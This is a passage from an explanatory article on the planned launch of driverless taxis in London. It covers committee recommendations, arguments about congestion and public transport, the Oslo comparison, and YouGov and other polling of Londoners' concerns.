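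Incidents have already occurred in London, although the test cars still have drivers. The committee heard of "disjointed interactions with emergency services", and Wolmar mentions an incident involving ambulances. The committee wants operators, the police and the other emergency services to coordinate more closely. This might include a phone line answered within seconds, a way for police to close streets to robotaxis remotely, and a manual control that a firefighter can use without special training.

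### Whether the cars are useful

Thomas Ableman, a former TfL strategy director, told the Assembly's June hearing that people were focusing too much on safety and too little on more important questions, such as whether the services would help meet London's transport needs (Visavadia, 2026, *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*). An extremely safe car can still make the city worse if it takes passengers from a bus that carries 60 people in the space of two or three cars. CILT's *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion* (2026) reports the same concern that more self-driving cars could conflict with the Mayor's strategy.

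A fare reflects only what the ride is worth to the passenger. Companies can reply that passengers decide what is useful when they choose to pay for a ride, but neither the passenger nor the operator compensates people who lose time stuck behind the car. BusinessLDN, the employers' group, also sees the launch as a chance for London to show that it can deploy AI "responsibly at scale" (BusinessLDN (2026)).

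London can accept Ableman's argument without caring less about safety. Regulators can require every service to meet a minimum safety standard, then decide how many cars to allow, and where, based on the service's effects on the city. The same car might do harm outside Oxford Circus at 6 pm and be very useful to a hospital cleaner going home to an outer suburb at 4 am.

Another witness, Nick Reed, who runs the consultancy Reed Mobility, offered Oslo as an alternative, according to Open Council Network (2026), which uses AI to summarise council meetings. Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, has tested shared self-driving vehicles as part of its own network, connecting passengers to buses and trains. A 2019 modelling study for Ruter found that traffic in the Oslo region could fall if drivers switched to shared self-driving vehicles, but could roughly double if everyone, including public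 transport passengers, travelled in self-driving vehicles without sharing.

The model's figures come from extreme cases, so they aren't a forecast for London. The difference between the two results depends on ride sharing, which Uber and Wayve do not offer. Shared rides also take longer and put strangers together with no staff on board. Oslo's approach needs public money, whereas investors are paying for Wayve's.

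The public transport-led model that the Assembly wants TfL to study could start with a few night services in places where a full-size bus runs nearly empty. TfL could compare the cost per passenger with that of the existing bus. Scotland's autonomous buses stopped running because too few people used them, which shows the risk of choosing a route to suit the technology.

### What Londoners think

YouGov surveyed 1,053 adult Londoners for the Greater London Authority (GLA) between 12 and 19 June 2026, starting four days after Uber opened the interest list. The GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports that 42 per cent opposed autonomous passenger vehicles in London and 29 per cent supported them. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 23 per cent of Londoners strongly opposed and 7 per cent strongly in favour. Random sampling error on the 13-point gap is about five points either way,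 so the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

YouGov described the vehicles as "self-driving cars operated for a ridesharing company", also known as driverless taxis or robotaxis, and asked whether people supported their use "in principle". The question did not mention a supervising driver. People who imagined an empty front seat might have answered differently about the service that began in September, so the result is a better measure of opinion on driverless rides than on Wayve's current supervised ones.

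Respondents could choose up to three concerns from a list:

| Concern | Share of Londoners |
|---|---|
| Response to unexpected situations, such as emergencies | 48% |
| Road danger or collisions | 41% |
| System failure or technical problems | 39% |
| No human driver | 28% |
| New technology that is not fully tested | 28% |
| Job losses | 25% |
| Cybersecurity or hacking | 13% |
| Cost | 12% |
| Privacy and personal data | 7% |
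| More congestion | 6% |

Only 4 per cent had no concerns. Congestion came last among the named concerns, at 6 per cent, although it was one of the main worries of the specialists who spoke to the committee. This supports Ableman's view that safety dominates the debate. But people could choose only three answers, so some of the other 94 per cent may also worry about traffic. Similarly, 7 per cent chose privacy as a main concern, but when YouGov asked about it separately, only 17 per cent trusted the companies a great deal or a fair amount with their personal data.

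The YouGov poll is compatible with 140,000 people joining Uber's list. Twenty-nine per cent of respondents said they were likely to use the vehicles, equivalent to about two million of London's roughly seven million adults. The 7 per cent who were "very likely" represent nearly half a million people, more than three times the number who signed up. The list includes only people interested enough to join, whereas YouGov also questioned people who had no interest in using the cars. Some of those who signed up may also oppose robotaxis as a policy but still want to try one.

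Other surveys also found caution. In a survey by the automotive data firm HPI, cited by the Assembly, 79 per cent of Londoners said they would not trust a driverless car or feel comfortable in one, and 21 per cent said they would. HPI surveyed over 2,000 people across the UK, so its London sample was probably only a few hundred. In April, Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026) found that a slim majority of people in the UK could name at least one benefit of driverless cars, but the most common single answer was that the cars had no benefits.

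Opinion may change once people have used the cars. In San Francisco, GrowSF, a political group that favours the technology, found that support for robotaxis rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to about two-thirds in 2025. Support could rise in London too, though a serious crash could reduce it.

Russell called the opposition "concerning" in the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026) and told the government and TfL to take it seriously. Wright reads the poll as support for the committee's approach to regulation, but YouGov didn't ask about that, and some opponents might prefer a ban to compulsory reports on empty miles.

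City Hall has moved towards the committee's position. In April, Khan's deputy for transport, Seb Dance, called the opportunities "unproven" (OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*). In November, Khan raised the possibility of a fleet cap, citing congestion, air quality and drivers' livelihoods, EconoTimes reports. TfL has yet to respond to the recommendations individually, but Wright expects them to inform the consent guidance it is drafting. Waymo responded to the political mood in September with a document called "Vision for London", saying it was ready to work with the city "to earn its consent".
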